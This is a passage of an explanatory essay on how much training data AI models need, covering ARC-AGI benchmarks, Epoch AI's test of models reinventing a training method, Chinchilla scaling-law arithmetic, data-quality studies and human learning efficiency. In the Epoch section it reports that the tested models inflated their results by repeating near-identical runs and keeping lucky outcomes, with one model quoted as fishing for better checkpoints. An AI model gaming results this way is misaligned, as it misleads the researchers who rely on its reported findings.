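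ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, consist of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out from a handful of examples the rule that turns one grid into another. Chollet meant each puzzle to be new, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can get around this. A model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks its solutions, and the developer trains it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover the style so densely that a supposedly new puzzle closely resembles one in the training data.

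The foundation believes that this happened, whether intentionally or not. In a test of Google's Gemini 3, the prompt presented the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. This shows that the model was trained on ARC material, though not how much of its score came from that material.

A developer could use the same loop to produce games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Companies seldom publish the contents of their training sets, so outsiders can't rule out that one has done so. The check for distinct games limits how much a solution to one game helps with another, but practice on thousands of varied games could still teach a model how to explore by pressing each key once, seeing what moves, then forming a guess and testing it.

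That would still be transfer, because the model would have practised a family of tasks and could then handle new members of the family without further training. Whether this fits the strong reading depends on what counts as a task. If each game is a task, the strong reading is false, because models now beat most people at games they have never played. If the task is "working out grid games with hidden rules", developers may well have supplied a lot of data for it.

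The scores from March cannot settle the question either, although the format had only just come out and should have been new to the models. OpenAI's retest in July suggests that the harness held models back, and nobody knows how the March models would have done with a better memory.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that today's reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and the field supplies an exact signal of success. Otherwise, they "remain bound to task-specific training", with practice on reasoning replacing practice on the answers. The scores since September make the claim about knowledge harder to defend, unless developers trained heavily on such games. They cast less doubt on the claim about feedback, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 may not know the goal at first, but the level ends when the player reaches it, and many jobs have no such signal.

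### Reinventing a training method

AI research is a less clean test of whether training carries over. *Can AI automate AI R&amp;D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which people had recently published and the models had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips, but no internet access.

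On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for this and excluded gains from rerunning the experiment. The method also seemed to copy techniques Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

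Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 began to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original, and neither did Fable 5, even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

The models that had seen the idea in training did better, as we would expect if the strong reading were true. But they were also newer and stronger in general, so exposure to the idea is only one possible cause. Having the paper was not enough, so some of the difficulty must lie in carrying out the work, which would be hard for a model however well its training covered the idea.

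Epoch also tested only one invention, and no human researchers attempted the same task under the same conditions. SDPO came from a research direction that turned out well, and other capable people working at the time did not find it. A model's failure to rediscover a particular method in one attempt is therefore weak evidence that it cannot invent.

But other tests point the same way. The company Prime Intellect had agents work without internet access to improve the result of a training task, after agents in earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the parts of the best solutions resembled ones already in the literature. In an evaluation by CRUX, a project at Princeton University, agents wrote papers on questions that researchers had studied, and those researchers judged the papers and rejected them.

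One result in mathematics is hard to explain if models can only recombine what they have read. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that reached 15% in Epoch's test, also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. The conjecture says that any network in which no single link is the only connection between two parts has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Nobody had proved this before, so the training data could not have contained a proof.

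A new proof can still be close to the training data, because a model learns from a huge written record of proofs. Other people or programs can also check each step. Developing a new training method takes expensive, noisy experiments, and the researcher has to decide which disappointing results to take seriously. Published papers contain few examples of this judgement. This difference is compatible with the idea that models do well where their training data was rich, if "rich" means that the data covered the relevant methods and habits of work, even if it didn't contain the answer.

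### Uneven ability

AI researchers call this pattern of strengths and weaknesses the jagged frontier. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra, a machine-learning researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that training data determines where models are strong or weak. He sees "no notable signs of generalization" and thinks that models learn whatever developers give them enough good examples of. He also thinks developers would already have trained superhuman models if they had "superhuman data".

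His evidence is mostly historical. The first large language models were good at recipes, gift ideas and advertising copy, which are common on the internet, and poor at programming and mathematics. Their programming improved when developers used public code. Von Werra counts 28 million public repositories, with more than a billion recorded changes a year and discussions of why programmers made them. Developers then turned to mathematics, searching the web again for university exercises and similar material. The makers of Qwen2.5-Math, a Chinese model, collected up to a trillion tokens.

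He says science is harder because papers report only the end of the process. The failed experiments, the arguments over a strange measurement and the decision to try something else rarely appear online. Epoch's results fit his explanation well.

The history fits other explanations too. There is plenty of data for code and mathematics, but computers can also check answers in both fields, and companies have spent heavily on them. Any of these could have caused the improvement. Von Werra acknowledges that larger models explain part of the progress in mathematics. He also describes how GPT-3 learned somewhat new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which is hard to explain if models don't generalise at all.

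Some people who follow AI closely offer Pokémon as a counterexample. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that an early version of its Claude model could not leave the house where Pokémon Red begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three of the game's eight gym leaders. Claude reportedly was not trained to play the game. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game.

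The improvement is real, but "not trained on Pokémon" can only mean that nobody had the model practise the game. The web is full of Pokémon walkthroughs, maps and tables of which creature beats which, and a model trained on web text will have read many of them. Developers have also trained models to use computers from screenshots. Combining that knowledge and skill to play the game shows a fair amount of transfer, but much less than learning a game from nothing would. ARC-AGI-3 is the better counterexample, since its unpublished games have no walkthroughs.

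### Near and distant tasks

The evidence is against the general claim that an AI system needs training data for each task. Kimi K3.1 Pro became good at exploits after Moonshot removed the security material from its later training, and models now solve games without being told the rules. But the evidence does not show that a model can do anything once it has learned enough other things. How often something appears in the training data still affects how well a model handles it, and a model lacks facts missing from that data until somebody supplies them. Agents are also much weaker at inventing training methods than at solving well-defined problems.

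A new task's distance from what the model has already learned therefore matters more than whether that exact task was in its training data. A developer who has covered one family of tasks can expect new tasks in that family to need few examples or none. This weakens the argument that data will run short, because many jobs share the same methods and so need considerably less data in total. An insurance claims handler and a loan officer, for example, both read documents, compare them with a set of rules and explain a decision.

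None of these studies measures how many examples a model needs for a distant task. Writing exploits is close to ordinary programming, and even the strangest ARC game takes place on a small grid, gives a clear sign of success and lasts a few minutes. The strong reading could still be true of work less like anything in these experiments, such as a nurse judging that a patient looks worse than their chart indicates.

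## What more data and better data buy

A developer whose model already covers a great many tasks will still want the next model to do them better. The argument about scarce data holds that each such improvement takes a multiple of the data used before. People often put this more loosely and say that the returns from data are near their peak, which can mean any of four things:

1. The supply has stopped growing, because developers have already collected most of the text that exists.
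2. Returns are diminishing, so each extra token improves a model less than the one before it.
3. The gains are nearly complete, and even unlimited data would improve a model only a little more.
4. Gains have fallen below the trend, so more data now helps less than past results predicted.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was referring to the supply of data when he spoke of "peak data" in late 2024. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a very short note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, interprets complaints about diminishing returns as being about the scaling trend. On that view, returns have always diminished, and something would be new only if results were worse than the known scaling laws predict.

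### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. The best-known one comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models had from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

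L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their measurements. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name a novelist will give a new character. A/N^α is the additional loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited amount of text.

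The paper gives the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Most of that is the floor of 1.69, which no amount of training removes. About two-thirds of the rest comes from the limited data.

The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β to two decimals had made the predictions worse. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants, with B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658, agree with the ratio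 of 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the original paper's parameter counts could be interpreted in ways that differed by up to 15.2%, but the ratio held up under every interpretation. The shape of the law and its practical advice have therefore survived, but anyone who uses it to calculate the value of more data has to say which constants they used.

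| Training tokens | Data term B/D^β, 2022 constants | Data term, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.179 | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| 100 trillion | 0.049 | 0.016 |

Ten times the data removes nearly half of the data term with the 2022 constants, and 57% with the corrected ones. The benefit of adding a fixed amount of text shrinks much faster as the dataset grows. With the 2022 constants, going from 1 trillion to 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.032. Adding a trillion tokens to 10 trillion lowers it by 0.0025, and adding a trillion to 100 trillion lowers it by 0.00014.

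Returns from data have therefore been diminishing all along, even in the years when language models improved fastest. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on 33 trillion, 110 times as many. Developers kept improving their models by multiplying the training data, as the formula implies they must. Diminishing returns alone don't show that progress is about to stop.

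The formula's data term is the most that unlimited text of the same kind could still lower the loss. At 33 trillion tokens, it is 0.067 with the 2022 constants and 0.024 with the corrected ones, if the formula still holds at that scale. This is a long extrapolation, because 33 trillion tokens is 66 times the most that any model in the original experiments was trained on. The constants also describe one particular mix of text, and a better mix would have different ones.

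### Why a small fall in loss can matter

DeepMind's comparison of two of its models suggests that a reduction of 0.05 matters, even from a loss of 1.9. Gopher, the earlier model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the two took about the same computation to train. Under the 2022 formula, Gopher has a loss of about 1.99, 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

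One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in 200 is hard, such as the result of a calculation, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average over the 200 tokens falls by only 0.011, even though the model now usually gets the calculation right.

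Small improvements also add up over long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. At 99.5% it finishes 61%.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. OpenAI published figures for its own models in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76, only 0.15 below GPT-4, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's partly because OpenAI measured them on computer code, which is more predictable than prose.

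The fall of 0.15 in loss did not necessarily produce the mathematics, because the later model also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4 and much more time to reason before it answered. A fall in loss can also be worth very little if it comes from better guesses about the layout of web pages or the wording of spam. The formula treats all tokens alike, so it can't distinguish these gains from learning to calculate.

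### Better text for the same computation

A developer can also improve the data without adding to it. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han reported an experiment that measured how much such improvements had helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and one public corpus, or collection of training text. The 2019 recipe came from OpenAI's GPT-2, and the 2025 recipe came from OLMo-2, an open American model.

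The corpora changed a great deal over those years. OpenWebText, from 2019, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. For UltraFineWeb, from 2025, the makers started with scrapes of the whole web, trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model, and kept those pages.

Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of recipe and corpus, using five computing budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. At each budget they looked for the best balance between model size and number of tokens. They trained all 49 combinations at one budget, just over 3 × 10^18 FLOPs. They ranked the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests with mostly multiple-choice questions, because the models had learned from different text and couldn't be ranked by loss.

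At the largest budget, going from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the computation. Going from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. These gains work out to about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from recipes.

The two gains overlapped. Upgrading both together gave savings in computation that grew 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. If the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a separate effect for each recipe and each corpus explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But that figure describes scores at a single budget, not savings in computation.

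The main limit of the experiment is its scale. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations, nearly 60,000 times the largest budget Patel and Han used, and today's leading models take more. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models. Small models have limited capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot, while a very large model can train on poor text along with good text and still benefit. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large computing budget would have to train on the same pages many times.

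The easy tests also limit what the results show. The Pile, a later corpus that includes patents, court opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material does little for multiple-choice questions in plain English. The two corpora might have ranked the other way round on a programming test, so the 12-fold gain on OLMES partly reflects how closely web filtering has come to match that kind of test. The full grid also used only one training run for each combination, and the results for The Pile and one of the recipes depended on extrapolation.

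The gain from better recipes may also be larger than 3.7-fold, because a small experiment doesn't measure whether a recipe makes larger training runs possible. Patel and Han point out that much research on models did this, by keeping larger runs stable and fitting them into memory.

Most of the corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so developers got large gains from much the same text by choosing from it more carefully. They could have made those gains even if the web had stopped growing. But selecting from a fixed archive can only help so much, and Patel and Han did not test text written by models or by paid experts.

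### Data progress or algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computing power and better algorithms. They measure the growth in computing power and call everything left over algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used this approach on hundreds of models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

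In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) objected that most of the remainder was better data. The main example compares two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training procedure as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the skills that people test. Llama 2 would probably know more about subjects that people don't test, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

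Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed an experiment to test it. Researchers could train models with an old and a new recipe, each on old and new data, with equal computation, and see where the gains came from. Patel and Han did roughly that, and their result supports part of Millidge's claim. They compared collections of web text, but Millidge also gives much of the credit to synthetic exercises and to specialists whom companies pay to write questions and answers. The Qwen3 example can't separate the effect of better data from that of more data, because Qwen3 had both.

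*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of the 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. All the improvements together, including the change from the older LSTM network to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. The design improvements overlapped, much as data and recipes did for Patel and Han.

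The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold at the easier of two loss targets to 29-fold at the harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and adopting Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

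This leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection among the possible causes, but they did not experiment with different datasets. They cite research that found most older web datasets within a factor of three of one another, and one newer dataset with a tenfold advantage. They also acknowledge, citing Patel and Han, that newer corpora such as UltraFineWeb may matter more.

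The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed kind of text, and a corpus selected for its educational value may do little to help a model predict that text. Patel and Han measured how well models answer questions, where such a corpus should help most. They also began with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest single gain in the other study.

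Whether a gain is credited to data or to algorithms also depends partly on how it is classified. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law under which developers with ten times the computing power should make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues count the switch as an algorithmic improvement, although in practice it was a decision to use more data.

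Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2024 estimate, reviewed the dispute in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and thinks both sides are partly right. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so conclusions about recent models require extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. On the other side, some estimates exclude models that learned from other models' output and still find very rapid progress, which is hard to explain by data alone. Ho does think better data are the more likely reason models improved during 2025, when training computation grew little.

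*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms worked best at large scale but suggests that researchers may have developed such algorithms because computing power kept growing. Something similar could be true of data. While text was plentiful, researchers had little reason to look for methods that did well with little of it, so the past decade's results may understate what they could find if data ran short.

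### Reports of a plateau

Whether gains have fallen below the trend is an empirical question, and people have confidently answered it both ways. In late 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Leaks to the press described the same thing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recounts these reports in its commentary *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. It answers that pretraining is only one part of building a model, and that developers were still making gains from later training and from letting models reason for longer.

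That answer has held up well as a forecast of progress in AI. It doesn't contradict Sutskever, who was talking about pretraining.

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years, gave a similar warning. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes the edition of 10 November 2026, by a panel of 12 experts. The panel says scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but new, high-quality data is now running short and computing power for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning. The warning mainly concerns supply and cost. A developer short of new text could still get the expected benefit from whatever text it adds.

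People most often answer such warnings by pointing to how quickly models are improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In mid-September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, which Epoch later revised to 169. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, a five-point rise should take more than four months, but this one took about two, so overall progress has not fallen below its trend.

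But the index can't show whether more pretraining data still improves models as much as expected, because a model's score depends on everything its developer did. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149. That difference equals about a year and a half of progress at the usual rate, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Even if pretraining had stopped improving during that time, the index would still have gone up.

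Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast the scores of reasoning models that anyone can download would rise over time if the loss of the underlying base model stayed the same. They rose 52% as fast as the best scores among such models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also applies to the largest companies' closed models.

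### Pretraining measured on its own

Loss is a better test because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Until November 2026, the leading American companies seldom published it. Pachocki's post gave the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

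Anthropic followed in December with its own curve, which also falls over time, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, known for the 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted an especially large drop for an unreleased model from November in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's figures as confirmation that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. That seems right for 2026. The same figures also make the 2024 reports of a plateau look more reasonable than they did at the time, because OpenAI's loss had been falling very slowly for years.

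It is less clear why it sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. If so, the slow years reflected engineering trouble more than any weakness in the data, and the steep fall is partly catching up and may not last. OpenAI's priorities probably played a part as well. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5 because the company had concentrated on the later stages of training, with a smaller model.

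Computing power alone doesn't seem to explain how capable Anthropic's models are. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many far fewer, as 机器之心 also reports. Better algorithms and better data must therefore account for much of their ability, though the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

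Magic, a smaller company, trained four models with a single recipe, each with roughly ten times the computation of the last, and published their losses in *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It measured loss on text that the models had not trained on, and in bits per byte, so that models that divide text into tokens differently can be compared.

| Training computation, approximate | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
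|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 operations | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 10^22 operations | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 10^23 operations | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10^24 operations | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

Loss fell at every step on all three kinds of text. The last step brought less than half the improvement of the one before, a sharper slowdown than the earlier steps would suggest. One run is too little to establish a break in the trend, since its settings may have been poor or it may have used somewhat less than ten times the computation of the previous run. Magic also found that its recipe matched DeepSeek's larger V4 base model with about a fiftieth of the computation. The better recipe therefore helped more than a tenfold increase in computing power would have.

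None of these curves separates the effect of data from the effects of model size and training method. For example, a larger share of code in OpenAI's training text would lower the loss on OpenAI's code even if the total amount of text stayed the same. But the rate at which people write did not increase sevenfold in February 2026, so the acceleration came mostly from what OpenAI did with its models, its computing power and the text it could already get.

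## How much data people and models need to learn

A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. A student who can solve quadratic equations after 20 worked examples is more sample-efficient than one who needs 200. But the second student may have missed earlier algebra lessons, so a fair comparison has to account for what each student already knew. The same problem affects the argument's third premise, that models need far more data than people do, because the size of the gap depends on how much of each one's earlier learning we count.

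In driving, the gap between people and models depends heavily on whether you count a person's earlier experience. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. But a 16-year-old has been awake for more than 90,000 hours, learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is nearly 7 million hours, which is over 300,000 times the teenager's driving practice but only about 70 times the teenager's hours awake. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at the same speed is about 3,600 times the teenager's hours awake.

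Patel says the gap is still at least a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 after counting the 16 years. That fits Tesla's mileage but not Waymo's. Mileage is only a rough guide to training data, since the companies train on selected recordings and simulated driving.

### A lifetime of language

In his main comparison, from June 2026, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes 210 million words, and he puts the total at about 200 million tokens. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Training on 10 trillion tokens gives a model 50,000 times as much language as the person, and training on 100 trillion gives it 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", and a full million-fold gap would require 200 trillion tokens.

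These ratios compare amounts of data, but people and models don't end up with the same skills. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on law, medicine and programming, which no person can do. Nobody knows how many tokens a model would need to match one ordinary adult.

Patel also uses robots as an example. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. The operator already knows how to reach for a cup, but by the age of 18 a person has been awake for only about 105,000 hours.

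Models also practise each exercise far more than people do. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts it hundreds or thousands of times.

### Evolution and the senses

Patel rejects the objection that evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining for people, because the genome is too small to hold the result. The genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome fits in 0.75 gigabytes, less than the 3 gigabytes Patel allows. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Storing a single bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome can't list every connection, though it can contain rules for wiring a brain.

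Evolution could still have supplied something smaller, such as good settings for the learning process or good loss functions, which define what the brain learns to improve. Patel thinks this is more likely. A good design can save a lot of data without containing any knowledge of English or driving. In that case, evolution explains part of the gap but doesn't remove it, because AI developers still have to find a comparable design. That design can't be very long, though, if it fits in less than a gigabyte.

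Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why a model needs so much training to learn new skills after pretraining. He says a model needs a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

Another objection is that a count of words leaves out what children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have used 100 times as much data as a person, down from 50,000 times.

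Measured in raw bits, a child receives more data than a language model. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries roughly 10 bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the eyes, a child receives about 300 terabytes of visual data by age 12. Forty trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, take up 80 terabytes. But the visual signal is extremely repetitive, because a room looks much the same from one second to the next.

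Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If vision makes up 99% of the sensory signal, a blind child receives about 3 terabytes by age 12, less than a twentieth of the text corpus. Patel estimates that deaf people who rely on signing and reading also encounter far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

This is good evidence that people's intelligence doesn't come from the sheer volume of sensory data, though the senses may still contribute a lot. A blind child still hears, touches and moves around, and can test a guess by trying something and noticing what happens. A model in pretraining can't choose what to read next or ask about what it got wrong.

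### Learning a language from one book

Models look much more data-efficient if we count only the data they need after pretraining. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual in the prompt, with no further training. It is unclear how much models can learn in context this way.

The best-known test uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no written texts. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book and a dictionary of Kalamang and asked them to translate to and from English. A person who didn't speak Kalamang did the same task with the same materials. Google's Gemini team ran the test again in 2024. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the models in both studies did fairly well but did not match the person. The person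 and the models had the same small amount of Kalamang to learn from, so the gap in efficiency on this test was far smaller than 50,000-fold.

It is less clear that the models learned the grammar. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences and words it shared with a correct translation.

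| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Its translated sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five of its example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations helped on their own, but they added little once the model had the examples. When the researchers annotated the example sentences word by word, the score for translating into Kalamang was 33.7, only 0.7 below the score with the whole book. A small translation model that they fine-tuned on about 1,200 of the book's sentence pairs did almost as well as Gemini with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues also criticise the original test because it had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and the person who took it may have kept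 learning from the test sentences.

Petty and colleagues tested translation with invented languages, which could not have been in any model's training data. They put a complete set of grammar rules and vocabulary in the prompt and counted a translation as right only if every word was correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect with very small grammars, so it can learn from rules as well as from examples. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules that a human language needs, and it also did worse on sentences of more than 20 words. Most of the models' errors were wrong words, made-up words or words left untranslated. The overlap scores that researchers usually rely on made the translations look much better than they were, which is a reason to distrust the Kalamang scores too.

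Training can improve this ability. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave small models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for little-known languages, and rewarded good translations. They then tested the models on five unrelated languages, including Kalamang. One model's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning the same model on correct translations lowered its score to 0.09, apparently because it learned the training languages and got worse at using the reference material. The grammar passages again helped least. A score of 0.27 is still poor, but the result suggests that skill in using reference material carries over from some languages to others.

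*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of learning from text than translation. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models were very unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for a new product. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. A model without the material solved fewer than 1%, so nearly all the successes came from learning in context. The ten models' average fell to 11.8% on tasks that required finding patterns in data or reasoning about a simulated environment.

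*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 95.5% of the requirements it examined came from the task or its material, usually from an explicit statement. It also reports that twelve methods for helping models use the material gave only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

These results are from models that are about a year old. The newest models can work out the rules of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, so they may well do better on these tasks too. We also can't tell from the 23.7% score how many of the tasks a person would solve after reading the same pages once.

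### Whether larger models could close the gap

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is larger than any current model. By Patel's figures, the brain is about 20 times as large as the leading models, if one synapse counts as one parameter. A model as large as the brain might learn as efficiently as a person.

Patel replies that even unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 10. This follows from the Chinchilla scaling law, in which a model with N parameters and D training tokens has a loss of E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

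The amount of computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest where adding 1% to N would help exactly as much as adding 1% to D:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term A/N^α is therefore β/α times the data term B/D^β, and the two terms add up to

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

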